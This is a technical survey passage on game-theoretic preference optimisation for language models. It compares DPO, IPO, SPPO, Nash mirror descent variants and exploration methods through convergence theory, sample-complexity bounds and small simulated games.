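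The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap a − b. Suppose one policy has a = ½ and b = −½, and another has a = −1 and b = −2. Both gaps are 1, so both policies have a DPO loss of 0.31 and an IPO loss of zero. But at β = 0.1, the second policy has divided the winner's probability by about 22,000 and the loser's by about 485 million. SPPO's loss is zero for the first policy and 4.5 for the second.

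That alone doesn't explain why training would lower the winner's probability. In a table with a separate number for each response, a gradient step on one pair always raises the winner. A neural network uses the same weights for both responses, which often have much of their wording in common, and lowering one can drag down the other. For a small DPO step, the change in the winner's log-probability is proportional to

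|g_w|² − g_w · g_l,

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the winner's log-probability changes by −0.6 units and the loser's by −2.4. The gap widens by 1.8 units, so the loss falls, while the probability lost by both responses goes to texts outside the pair. Wu and colleagues cite an observation by Pal and colleagues (2024) that DPO lowers the loser's probability but barely changes the winner's.

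SPPO doesn't prevent this on the first step, because all three losses push the winner up and the loser down with equal force when a and b are zero. If the first step takes a to −0.06 and b to −0.24, SPPO then pushes about twice as hard on the winner as on the loser, because a is further from its target than b is. With the same gradients, the winner's probability begins to rise, whereas under DPO, which still pushes equally on both, it keeps falling.

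But when η is large, SPPO's target for the winner may be impossible to reach. With η = 1,000 and a = ½, the target requires multiplying the winner's probability by e^500. The earlier 200-token response, whose tokens each have a probability of one half, starts at about e^−139 and can grow by a factor of about e^139 at most, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In practice, the loss sets the direction of training, and how far the policy moves depends on when the developer stops.

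### Win rates against log-odds

The difference between the methods is easier to see with only two responses, A and B. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, the policy starts at 50% each, and η = 1/β = 10. Against this policy, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 40%, so one multiplicative step sets the odds of A to e^(10 × 0.2) = e², or about 7.4 to 1.

IPO gives the same answer if its target gap is ½. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states the loss with that target. Wu and colleagues' version uses a target of 1, which amounts to doubling the learning rate. With a target of ½, 70% of the comparisons pull the gap towards +½ and 30% pull it towards −½. The squared loss is smallest at their average, 0.2, and dividing by β gives a log-odds of 2. A target of 1 would give a log-odds of 4, or odds of about 55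 to 1.

SPPO with true win rates gives a ratio of about 5 to 1. The exact log Z_t is 5.43, but SPPO uses the constant 5 in its place, so the targets for A and B are again slightly too high for any policy to meet. The closest fit changes the policy less than the exact update does.

To predict a 70% preference, a − b must equal log(7/3), or about 0.85. Dividing by β = 0.1 multiplies this by 10, so DPO gives A odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,780 to 1. The data and penalty strength are the same as for the other methods, but DPO converts the preference into log-odds, while they use a difference in win rates.

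Part of this contrast is just scale. When agreement is near 50%, the log-odds are about four times the margin above one half, so DPO with β = 0.4 should resemble a multiplicative step with η = 10. The table gives the odds of A under each for several levels of agreement.

| Share preferring A | Multiplicative step or IPO, η = 10 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.65 | 7.4 | 1.65 |
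| 70% | 7.4 | 4,780 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 134 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 97,500 |
| 100% | 148 | No limit | No limit |

Retuning β makes the methods agree on weak preferences but not on strong ones, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, whereas log-odds grow without limit. When a preference is unanimous, IPO still leaves B some probability, but under DPO no finite gap in log-probability is large enough, so only early stopping or the limits of the network keep B's probability above zero. This difference matters in practice because a dataset with one verdict per pair looks unanimous on every pair, even if the next annotator would have disagreed. Calandriello and colleagues write that Azar and colleagues designed IPO partly because DPO can drift towards giving a single response.

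### Cycles and repeated DPO

In the three-response cycle where each response beats the next 70% of the time, none of these methods changes a uniform policy. Each response wins half the time against that policy, so multiplicative weights, IPO and SPPO make no update. DPO makes none because it fits equal scores to the three responses.

Suppose the starting policy gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One multiplicative step with η = 10 changes these to about 57%, 15% and 28%. DPO with β = 0.1, using the starting policy both to draw pairs and as the reference, gives 52%, 1% and 47%. With β = 0.4, DPO gives the same result as the multiplicative step to the nearest percentage point.

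The two match because, as Halpern and colleagues' result implies, the scores that DPO fits must predict each response's actual average win rate against the responses in the data. When the data come from π_t, that average is P(y ≻ π_t), the quantity that multiplicative weights uses. For preferences near 50%, σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4, so the fitted scores are about four times the win rates, up to a constant. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs and a moving reference therefore approximates multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 4/β, even though no set of scores can represent the cycle.

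Wu and colleagues object that DPO is not inherently iterative and has no guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium. The approximation suggests that the two methods differ less than this implies. If repeated DPO settles on a policy that gives every response some probability, the fitted scores must all be equal, so every response wins half the time against the policy, and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game. But when preferences form a cycle, repeated DPO also spirals outward, as multiplicative weights does. When preferences are strong, the approximation fails and DPO takes much larger steps.

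If the Bradley–Terry model holds, we can calculate repeated DPO exactly. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp( r(y)/β ), so after T rounds

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) exp( T r(y) / β ).

This is the RLHF solution with β/T in place of β. In the two-response example, two rounds with β = 0.1 give odds of about 23 million to 1, the same as one round with β = 0.05. The rounds gradually remove the penalty, so the policy approaches the highest-scoring response, which is also the equilibrium of the original game.

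Extra rounds do have a practical benefit that this formula doesn't show. Calandriello and colleagues point out that when a fixed dataset omits some responses, DPO has infinitely many solutions. Shrinking the probability of every response in the data by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged, so the loss stays the same even as probability moves to responses nobody compared. When new rounds sample from the current policy, the judge can compare those responses too.

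### Online IPO as self-play

Ordinary IPO trains on a fixed dataset, so it improves the policy against a fixed opponent. Calandriello and colleagues change only where the pairs come from. In online IPO, the current policy generates both responses, a learned judge compares them, and a gradient step updates the policy. This step treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so the gradient does not account for how changing the policy would change the samples.

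With a fixed source, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is the best reply to that source in the regularised game. If the policy itself is the source, training can converge only to a policy that is the best reply to itself, which is the condition for the game's equilibrium. This version of IPO therefore has the same solution as Nash learning, although IPO was designed without a game in mind.

The paths agree as well as the endpoint. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy climbs its own payoff in the regularised game against a frozen copy of itself. For a response y drawn from π, both average

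∇ log π(y) · [ P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y) / μ(y) ) ].

As shown earlier in this section, averaging over opponents turns verdicts into win rates, and the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The proof uses both facts. One difference is that each IPO comparison adjusts both responses' probabilities, while the self-play gradient adjusts only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which adjusting both reduces the noise.

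Their result weakens one of Wu and colleagues' arguments for SPPO, that its advantage over IPO comes from its close connection with policy gradients. IPO has the same connection when its pairs come from the current policy. If π_t is also the reference, then in the first step of a round the average gradients of SPPO, IPO and DPO are all multiples of ∇ log π(y) [ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ], averaged over responses from π_t. The choice of loss therefore affects only the size of that step, which the developer sets anyway. Any advantage of one loss over another must come from later steps or from how the developer selects the pairs.

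With a fixed reference, online DPO generally settles on a policy other than the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium is never a stationary point of online DPO unless the responses are equally preferred. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A with probability 88%, while online DPO's policy produces it with probability 99.98%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, just as it is a solution of DPO on a fixed dataset.

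### Nash-MD by policy gradient

Nash-MD's exact step is as hard to compute for text as the multiplicative weights update. The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, replaces it with a policy gradient. It draws y from the current policy and an opponent y′ from Nash-MD's geometric mixture, then moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y) / μ(y) ) ].

The bracketed term is positive if the response beats its opponent by more than the penalty. The developer chooses w, the reference's weight in the mixture. At w = 0 the method is self-play, and at w = 1 it trains against the fixed reference.

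With a fixed w, the policy converges to a point slightly away from the regularised equilibrium, as it does in exact Nash-MD with a constant learning rate. Calandriello and colleagues show that the mixture at that point, not the trained policy, is the exact equilibrium of a regularised game whose penalty is τ/(1 − w) instead of τ. For w = 0.125, this raises a penalty of 0.1 to about 0.114. They also combine the mixture with the IPO loss in a method called IPO-MD, which has the same fixed point but draws both responses from the mixture.

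Sampling from the mixture runs into the original obstacle again, because the mixture's normalising factor is also a sum over all texts. Calandriello and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities for the next token and renormalise over the vocabulary at each position. This takes little compute but gives a different distribution over whole responses. A true geometric mixture would give more probability to an opening that both models are likely to continue in the same way, whereas the token-by-token mixture doesn't account for later tokens. Zhang and colleagues list sampling only from the current model as an advantage of INPO.

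### Avoiding the inner loop

SPPO, INPO and DNO all define the next policy as the one that minimizes a loss. Finding that policy takes an inner loop of gradient steps, which a developer has to stop before it fully converges. Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors accumulate, since each round starts from the previous round's approximation. Chen and colleagues note that more steps reduce the error but require more computation.

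EGPO's answer is a loss for which one gradient step, instead of a full minimisation, performs the update. Zhou and colleagues obtain it from an online variant of IPO. The generalised loss separates the source of the pairs from the opponent, ν, that determines the win rates. It averages

( log( π(y) / μ(y) ) − log( π(y′) / μ(y′) ) − [ P(y ≻ ν) − P(y′ ≻ ν) ] / τ )².

For a table of N responses with one logit each, we can check the equivalence directly. If the pairs are uniformly random, the gradient for each response's logit is 4/N times the amount by which log( π(y)/μ(y) ) − P(y ≻ ν)/τ exceeds its average over all responses. A gradient step of size ητN/4 from π_t therefore gives

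log π(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ ν) + constant,

which is exactly the mirror descent update for the regularised game. EGPO's trial step sets ν to π_t, and its corrected step sets ν to the trial policy.

The optimistic update works the same way without the reference. Multiplying the loss by τ and letting τ go to zero removes the squared log-ratios, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The remaining loss is linear in the log-ratio gap, and one step of the right size adds η P(y ≻ ν) to each logit. The forecast policy serves as ν, and each round takes two steps. Chen and colleagues list EGPO, the optimistic update and plain mirror descent as needing only single gradient steps. Avoiding the inner loop therefore depends on how a developer implements an update, and does not require a forecast or a trial step.

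The equivalence is exact only for the table. A language model can't draw uniformly from all possible texts, and almost every such draw would be gibberish. If the pairs come from π_t instead, each response's gradient is multiplied by π_t(y), so common responses move more than rare ones. In the hand-worked round, multiplicative weights with η = 1 raises C's logit by 0.04 and A's by 0.02, relative to a response that wins half the time. With pairs drawn from the policy, the changes are proportional to 0.008 for C and 0.010 for A, so A gains more although C has the higher win rate. Dividing by π_t(y) would correct this on average, but for a 200-token text the multiplier could be around e^139. The network also shares weights across responses, so a step on one changes the probabilities of others. EGPO's theorem allows for random noise in the estimated win rates, but neither of these distortions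 is random noise.

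## Proofs that count samples and errors in the learned preferences

Theorems about exact updates assume that the developer knows every response's win rate. In a real training run, the developer estimates win rates from a few comparisons, a learned judge that makes errors decides those comparisons, and the training data include only responses that the policy produces. A smaller group of theorems accounts for these limits. The reliance on the policy's own responses is the hardest limit to overcome, because a good response that the policy almost never gives may never enter the data.

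### Sampling error and coverage

Random error in the win rates is the mildest problem. An estimate from five comparisons has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes 2,500 comparisons. When the learning rate is small, these errors partly cancel over many rounds. Limited information still slows convergence. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in two-player zero-sum games where each player sees only its own payoff, the final strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of about T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. A developer has an easier task, because the judge can compare any two responses.

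Extra comparisons don't help with a response that never appears. Coverage is the degree to which the training data include the responses that matter. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, measure it for a policy π, with data from the reference policy μ, by

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / μ(y).

C(π) is 1 when π and μ match, and higher values mean worse coverage. If π always gives the same response y, C(π) is 1/μ(y), the average number of samples from μ it takes for y to appear.

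*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* gives an example with one prompt and three responses. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C. The reference policy answers A and C with probability e^(−1/(4τ)) each, and B otherwise. At τ = 0.01, it answers A about once in 72 billion samples. A policy that always answers A beats the reference policy almost every time. Its KL penalty is 1/4, which still leaves it a margin of 1/4 in the regularised game.

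With exact win rates, mirror descent solves this easily. A's win rate is initially 50 percentage points above B's, so at η = 1 and τ = 0.01, A becomes as common as B after about 69 rounds. INPO, however, trains on pairs sampled from the current policy, and in nearly all of them both responses are B. The log-ratio gap between a response and itself is zero for every policy, so these pairs give no gradient. The policy stays at the reference and produces B again in the next round. With 20,000 pairs per round, the chance that A or C appears in 1,000 rounds is about 0.1%.

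The number of samples INPO needs can therefore grow exponentially in 1/τ. Reducing τ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the average wait for A from about 270,000 samples to 72 billion. A network trained on many prompts might avoid such a long wait, because training on other prompts could raise A's probability through the shared weights, but the example doesn't include this effect.

### How many pairs one round of DNO needs

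Rosset and colleagues bound how far one round of DNO's regression lands from the exact multiplicative weights update. They measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of responses. Its square, averaged over prompts, is at most of order

C_t R² log( |Π| / δ ) / N.

The bound contains five quantities:

- N is the number of training pairs.
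- |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- R limits how much any response's log-probability can change in the round.
- C_t measures coverage. It compares the trained policy's squared errors on responses from the exact update and from the trained policy itself with its squared errors on the training pairs.

If Π contains every possible setting of a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters, log |Π| is about 78 billion. Taken literally, the bound requires far more pairs than developers collect. A network may need much less data than that, but the theorem doesn't show it.

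An exact update with learning rate η multiplies a response's probability by at most e^η, so pairs from the current policy cover the next policy well when η is small. If the trained policy moves no further than the exact update, C_t is at most e^(2η), which is about 7.4 at η = 1 but too large to be useful at η = 1,000.

The theorem assumes exact win rates and covers only one round. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors from different rounds to add up, but don't prove it. The example with A, B and C shows that the damage can be much larger than the sum. At η = 1, one exact update without the KL penalty raises A's probability from about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, so a policy left unchanged is within 10⁻¹¹ of the exact update in total variation. Yet 50 exact updates would make A as common as B, while a policy that is never updated still loses to A almost every time. Small errors in a rare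 response's probability matter because each update multiplies the result of the previous one.

### Exploring on purpose

Theorists often state guarantees for whole training runs in terms of regret, which here means the sum over rounds of the margin by which the best fixed rival beats the current policy in the regularised game. If regret over T rounds grows like √T, the average policy's duality gap shrinks like 1/√T.

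Ye, Xiong and colleagues proved such a √T bound in 2024. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, their bound avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ. The method fits an explicit preference model to the comparisons and trains a second policy to explore where that model is uncertain. It also requires a minimax oracle, a procedure that returns the equilibrium of any game it is given. The convergence theorems for exact updates address how long it takes to compute that equilibrium.

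Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), the method that the 2026 paper proposes, needs neither a fitted preference model nor a minimax oracle. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from a separate explorer policy. Estimate the win rate of every response collected so far against fresh samples from the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the regularised mirror descent update by squared error on those pairs. Add a term that rewards giving the current policy's own responses a high probability, which keeps the new policy close to the current one.
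3. Choose the next explorer. It should produce responses on which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree strongly, although the pairs collected so far barely distinguish between the two.

The third step addresses the failure in the example. When the data contain only B, a policy that mostly answers A fits them as well as the reference does, but the two give A very different probabilities. An explorer that maximises this difference would produce A, and the judge would then find that A wins.

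ENPO's regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the number of policies, the failure probability, a limit on log-ratios and a coefficient that measures how often the explorer can keep finding new disagreements. If these stay fixed, halving τ multiplies the required number of rounds by about 16, whereas in the INPO example halving τ squares the required number of samples.

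The constants are still far too large for training. At τ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 10¹⁷ rounds to guarantee an average margin of one percentage point, even with the most favourable values it allows. The number of comparisons per round grows as the cube of the round number, so the hundredth round requires about a million. The paper leaves reducing this number to future work.

A second algorithm, BENPO, goes back to fitting a preference model and using a minimax oracle. In return, the sum of its duality gaps over T rounds is at most of order

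d log( T |𝒫| / δ ) / τ,

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference functions, one of which must be correct, and d measures how many informative comparisons it takes to tell them apart. The total therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

For language models, the paper replaces ENPO's search for an explorer with DENPO, an approximation that takes less computation. In three rounds of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a learning rate of 133, DENPO's average win rate was 52.0% and INPO's was 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With a learning rate of 1,067 and a weaker KL penalty, DENPO reached 58.3%, while INPO fell to 30.2%, below the original model's 34.8%. DENPO also includes the term that keeps successive policies close, and its advantage appeared only with larger steps, so the gain may come more from stability than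 from exploration.

### Solving a small game for each prompt

Hosseini and colleagues do no training. For each prompt, they draw N responses from a fixed model and ask a judge to compare every pair. They then solve the game among those responses and draw the answer from the solution. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm solves the game exactly with a linear program. Their other algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, starts from equal probabilities, applies the optimistic update, and returns the average policy.

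Here an update only changes a table of N probabilities, so the developer can run hundreds of exact rounds quickly. The average policy is also a table, so computing it doesn't require storing old models. This removes two of the main obstacles to applying the convergence theorems, namely approximate updates and averages that are hard to compute.

The remaining errors come from the judge and the choice of responses. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and let C be the worst coverage of any policy, which is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If N is at least 4C log(2/ε), the duality gap under people's true preferences is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash. For Nash Mirror Descent, this gap is at most 5εC after about (2 log N + 1/2)/(εC) rounds at a learning rate of 1/2.

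With ten equally likely responses and a judge error of one percentage point, these formulas give 212 samples and 113 rounds. They guarantee that no rival wins more than 65% of the time against Best-of-Nash, or 75% against Nash Mirror Descent. The guarantees are this weak, despite the small average error, because all of the error could fall on one important pair. Here, the judge could be wrong by seven points on that pair and exact on every other. Hosseini and colleagues use this possibility to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bound of lower order than εC, though their lower bound has a smaller constant, about 0.35.

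The bound is useless for free text. If the model can produce the 200-token response from the earlier examples, C is at least e^139, so the guarantee would need about that many samples and a judge with almost no error. However many texts are possible, the method still finds an approximate equilibrium according to the judge, but only among the N sampled responses.

In the experiments, Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a fine-tuned Llama 3 model as the judge. For 100 prompts per dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared the chosen answers with the dataset's reference answers. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

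| Dataset | One sample from the model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, both methods roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the same model. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the differences between the two algorithms mean little. The gains over a single sample don't show how much the equilibrium contributes, because any sensible way of choosing among 64 responses should beat picking one at random.

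The method requires no fine-tuning and works with models available only through an interface. But it needs 64 generated responses and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt, whereas a developer fine-tunes a model only once. It also can't recover good answers the model almost never generates, and Hosseini and colleagues say fine-tuning remains necessary in such cases.

### Allowing for errors in the preferences

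Inference-time alignment still treats the judge's preferences as correct when it solves the game. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, instead look for a policy that does well under every plausible set of preferences. A table of pairwise probabilities counts as plausible if its KL divergence from the judge's table, summed over all pairs, is at most a budget ρ. Each pair's divergence is between the two tables' distributions over which option wins.

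An adversary needs little of its budget to reverse a close preference. Lowering a 52% preference to 50% uses about 0.0008, while lowering an 80% preference to 50% uses about 0.22. With a budget of 0.1 for one pair, the adversary can lower a 52% preference to about 30%, or an 80% preference to about 60%. A policy that relies on narrow margins can therefore do badly under preferences nearly the same as the judge's.

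In the robust game, the developer picks a policy, and the adversary then picks a rival policy and a table within the budget. The two sides no longer have the same choices, so one policy playing against itself is not enough. The adversary's best choice is also hard to find, because the value of the rival policy depends on the table and vice versa.

Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty γ on the adversary's changes to the table. The resulting game has four players: the policy, the rival, the table and the penalty. The algorithm updates all four with an optimistic form of mirror descent. For a finite set of responses, the average policy's worst-case value is within O(1/√T) + ργ_min of the best possible, where γ_min is the smallest penalty the algorithm allows.

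The second term can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), so the term is at least ρ/(4τ). At ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, it is at least 0.25, the difference between winning 50% and 25% of the time. An additional assumption removes the term. The constant in front of 1/√T can also grow as e^(1/τ) divided by the reference's smallest response probability, which again makes the bound too loose to be useful for free text.

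Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea in three settings, and they state that none of the experiments verifies the theorems. The first setting had 60 artificial games, each a cycle of three responses with one narrow margin and two wide ones. When the training and test budgets matched, the robust policy had a higher worst-case value than the ordinary Nash policy in every game. The average gain was 0.016 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.049 at 0.4. But policies trained with a budget of 0.4 were too cautious for test budgets of 0.1 or less, where they did worse on average than ordinary ones.

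The second experiment used 8,000 prompts from film reviews, eight candidate continuations for each, and three artificial groups of annotators. Ahmed and colleagues varied the groups' shares of the population and counted how often the mixed population preferred the robust policy to the ordinary one by any margin. It did so in at least 77% of the mixtures at every combination of training and test budgets. The percentage was highest, at up to 99%, for mixtures close to the original population. The robust policy probably also beat the ordinary one under the original preferences, so robustness may not explain the whole gain.

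In the third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write summaries. They used one judge in training and three other language models as judges in testing. In five of six comparisons, the test judges preferred the robust model's summaries over Nash-MD's 58% to 73% of the time. The sixth was a tie, at 49%. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, while Nash-MD's opponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing for uncertain preferences.

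### Which results apply to neural networks

| Result | What the theorem covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DNO | One round of training | Finite set of policies containing the exact update; exact win rates |
| Ye and colleagues | A whole training run | Fitted preference model; minimax oracle |
| ENPO | A whole training run | Finite set of policies containing the exact updates, except very near equilibrium; exact search for the explorer |
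| BENPO | A whole training run | Finite set of preference functions containing the true one; minimax oracle |
| Inference-time alignment | One prompt, without training | No possible response too rare under the reference |
| Robust alignment | The average policy for one prompt | Finite set of responses |

A neural network with a fixed number of bits per parameter can represent only finitely many policies, so the DNO and ENPO theorems can in principle apply to networks. Both also assume that training finds the lowest-loss policy in that set, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, and that the network can represent the exact updates.

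Inference-time alignment can use any network because it samples from the model without changing it. For robust alignment, the theorem's guarantee covers the table of probabilities but not the sampled gradient steps used to fine-tune the Qwen model.

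## Simulated games with a known equilibrium

In a game with ten responses, a researcher can compute a policy's duality gap exactly after every round, which is impossible for a language model. Researchers can therefore check the convergence theorems directly in small artificial games. In the published simulations, plain multiplicative weights cycles and a fixed penalty leaves a bias, as the proofs predict. But these simulations use exact preferences, at most 100 responses and often thousands of rounds.

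### A cycle of three responses

Liu and colleagues test COMAL, their method with a moving reference, on three responses that form a cycle. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. In such a cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, meaning the winner's win rate minus 50%. The margins for A, B and C are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, which give equilibrium probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

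Every method starts from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where the duality gap is 0.28. The learning rate η is 0.3, and the penalty τ is 0.1 for INPO and COMAL. The gaps in the table come from Liu and colleagues' plots and from direct calculation using the preferences.

| Method | Rounds shown | Behaviour | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, iterative IPO, SPPO | About 5,000 | Spirals outwards | Swings between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 |
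| Iterative DPO | About 100 | Cycles between nearly deterministic policies | Swings between roughly 0.3 and 0.8 |
| INPO | About 1,000 | Settles away from the equilibrium | 0.06 |
| COMAL | 5,000 | Converges to the equilibrium | About 10⁻¹¹ |

The first row shows the outward spiral that the KL identity predicts. Near the equilibrium, each turn takes about 100 rounds and increases the distance from it by about 22%.

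Repeated DPO approximates multiplicative weights with four times the learning rate, which seems to explain why iterative DPO reaches its extremes faster. At that rate, a lap takes about 26 rounds and more than doubles the distance from equilibrium, so a few laps are enough to reach the extremes. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the cause is each round ending close to a deterministic policy. That doesn't seem right for the first round, because an exact DPO step from this start with β = 1/0.3 gives about 17%, 47% and 36%.

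INPO's result also agrees with the theory. Solving the equilibrium condition for the regularised game gives probabilities of about 27.5%, 28.0% and 44.5%. Always answering C beats this policy 52.9% of the time.

COMAL removes the bias by replacing the reference every 25 rounds, 200 times in all. Near the equilibrium, 25 rounds cover only about half of the distance to the solution of each regularised game. Each block of 25 rounds still brings the policy roughly 12% closer to the equilibrium of the original game, which supports Liu and colleagues' theorem that approximate solutions are sufficient. Progress is slow, and reducing the gap from 0.28 to 0.02 takes roughly 500 rounds.

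After three rounds at this learning rate, the three methods barely differ. COMAL and INPO are still identical because COMAL hasn't updated its reference yet. Plain multiplicative weights gives 18.2%, 47.8% and 34.0%, and the other two are within about 0.1 percentage points of that. All three have a gap of about 0.27, so a developer who stopped there could not tell the method that converges from the one that diverges.

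### Poker

Wang and colleagues use Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards and one round of betting, to motivate MPO, their method that uses a moving reference. They report that the final policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO, converge poorly even in this small game. They regard these methods as approximations to mirror descent, so the result suggests that the problem with the final policy persists when neural networks replace exact updates.

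In Kuhn poker, unlike in a preference game, players have hidden information and the two seats are not equivalent, since the player who acts first loses slightly on average under perfect play. A policy that plays against a copy of itself must therefore learn to play both seats.

In a separate illustration by Wang and colleagues, mirror descent circles the equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent converges. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but increases the bias, as the theorems for regularised games predict.

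### How fast penalised methods converge

Zhou and colleagues test EGPO, which takes a trial step before each corrected step, on random games. They draw each preference probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so on average a quarter of all triples of responses form a cycle. The games have ten responses when the policy is a table of probabilities, and 100 when it is a small neural network. Some runs use exact updates, and others estimate each update from 100 samples.

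The experiments compare EGPO with mirror descent, online IPO, Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG at several penalty strengths, using the same learning rate for every method at each strength. With exact tabular updates, EGPO's gap falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, consistent with its theorem. The plots stop at 10⁻⁶ because of limited numerical precision. EGPO's lead is largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty tested. At stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent is about as fast, which suggests the trial step matters mainly when the penalized game is close to the original.

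Nash-MD levels off at a larger gap, as expected with a constant learning rate. Nash-MD-PG, its policy-gradient version, converges only when the penalty is strong.

Online IPO doesn't converge exponentially, even with exact updates to a tabular policy. This version draws its response pairs from the current policy, as developers usually do, while Zhou and colleagues' versions of mirror descent and EGPO draw them uniformly from all responses.

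These results measure the gap in the regularised game, so they show how quickly each method reaches its penalised target but not how good the target is.

### The largest comparison

Chen and colleagues measure the gap in the original game. They compare mirror descent, SPPO, MPO, ONPO, EGPO and the optimistic update. They run mirror descent with and without a penalty, and set the penalty to 0.001 in every method that uses one. They use the same sizes as Zhou and colleagues' simulations, with ten responses for tables and 100 for networks.

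Chen and colleagues construct each game to have known equilibria. They first choose some random policies that give every response positive probability, then generate random preferences under which every response ties with each chosen policy. Each chosen policy is therefore an equilibrium that uses all the responses, as their theorem assumes.

The construction also allows games with no chosen policy. With ten or 100 responses, such a game typically has a single equilibrium that gives at least one response zero probability, so the older theorem by Wei and colleagues applies instead.

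With tabular policies, the optimistic update's final policy converges exponentially in every game, again down to the plotting limit of 10⁻⁶. It converges faster when the smallest positive singular value of the preference matrix is larger. This value is related to the constant C in the theorem. With neural policies, the optimistic update still does better than the alternatives.

The penalised methods that converge stop at a nonzero gap set by the penalty. By Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the regularised equilibrium has a gap of at most 2τ ln N in the original game when the reference is uniform over N responses. At τ = 0.001, that is 0.0046 for ten responses and 0.0092 for 100, so no rival wins more than about 50.5% of the time. The difference between this gap and 10⁻⁶ confirms the theory but would hardly matter to someone using the model.

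Chen and colleagues also find that the final policy of penalised mirror descent does much better than the average policy. When the final policy converges exponentially, the average still includes the poor early policies, whose weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. With plain multiplicative weights, the average policy does better than the final one.

The optimistic update converged at a higher learning rate than the theorem covers. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rates on 100 sampled games, and the rate they chose for tables corresponds to η of at least 3.6. If margins can reach one half, the theorem requires η below 1. Larger steps can be stable because, near the equilibrium, the update changes each response's probability in proportion to that probability. For example, if three responses form a cycle in which each always beats the next, the update converges near the equilibrium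 for any η below 2. With ten responses, the probabilities are usually smaller, so the limit can be higher.

### Why three methods failed

SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge in these games, even after an extensive search over learning rates. All three use an inner loop to approximate each update, and Chen and colleagues limited the loop to ten gradient steps. They suggest ten steps may have been too few, but they rejected a longer loop because these methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others.

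The inner loop is probably why ONPO failed, because ONPO with exact updates is the optimistic update, which did best. At the settings chosen for SPPO, including an inner learning rate of 0.03, ten gradient steps cover only about 6% of the distance to the intended update when a table gives each of ten responses a probability of 0.1.

MPO may also have failed because its opponent changes too rarely. In Chen and colleagues' version, which follows Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm, the reference also serves as the opponent and stays fixed for 1,000 steps. With such a weak penalty, exact steps would push the policy towards the best reply to an old opponent, and the resulting policy would become the next reference. COMAL is nearly the same method in theory, but it converges in Liu and colleagues' game because its opponent is the current policy and its updates are accurate.

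So the comparison is better evidence against very short inner loops than against the three update rules. Real training usually uses longer loops. For example, one round takes about 310 gradient steps in Liu and colleagues' language-model experiments.

Zhou, Fazel and Du, who developed EGPO, also co-wrote Chen and colleagues' paper, and the simulations build on EGPO's code. An independent comparison with longer inner loops would be more informative. Chen and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the result on a language model because of limited resources.

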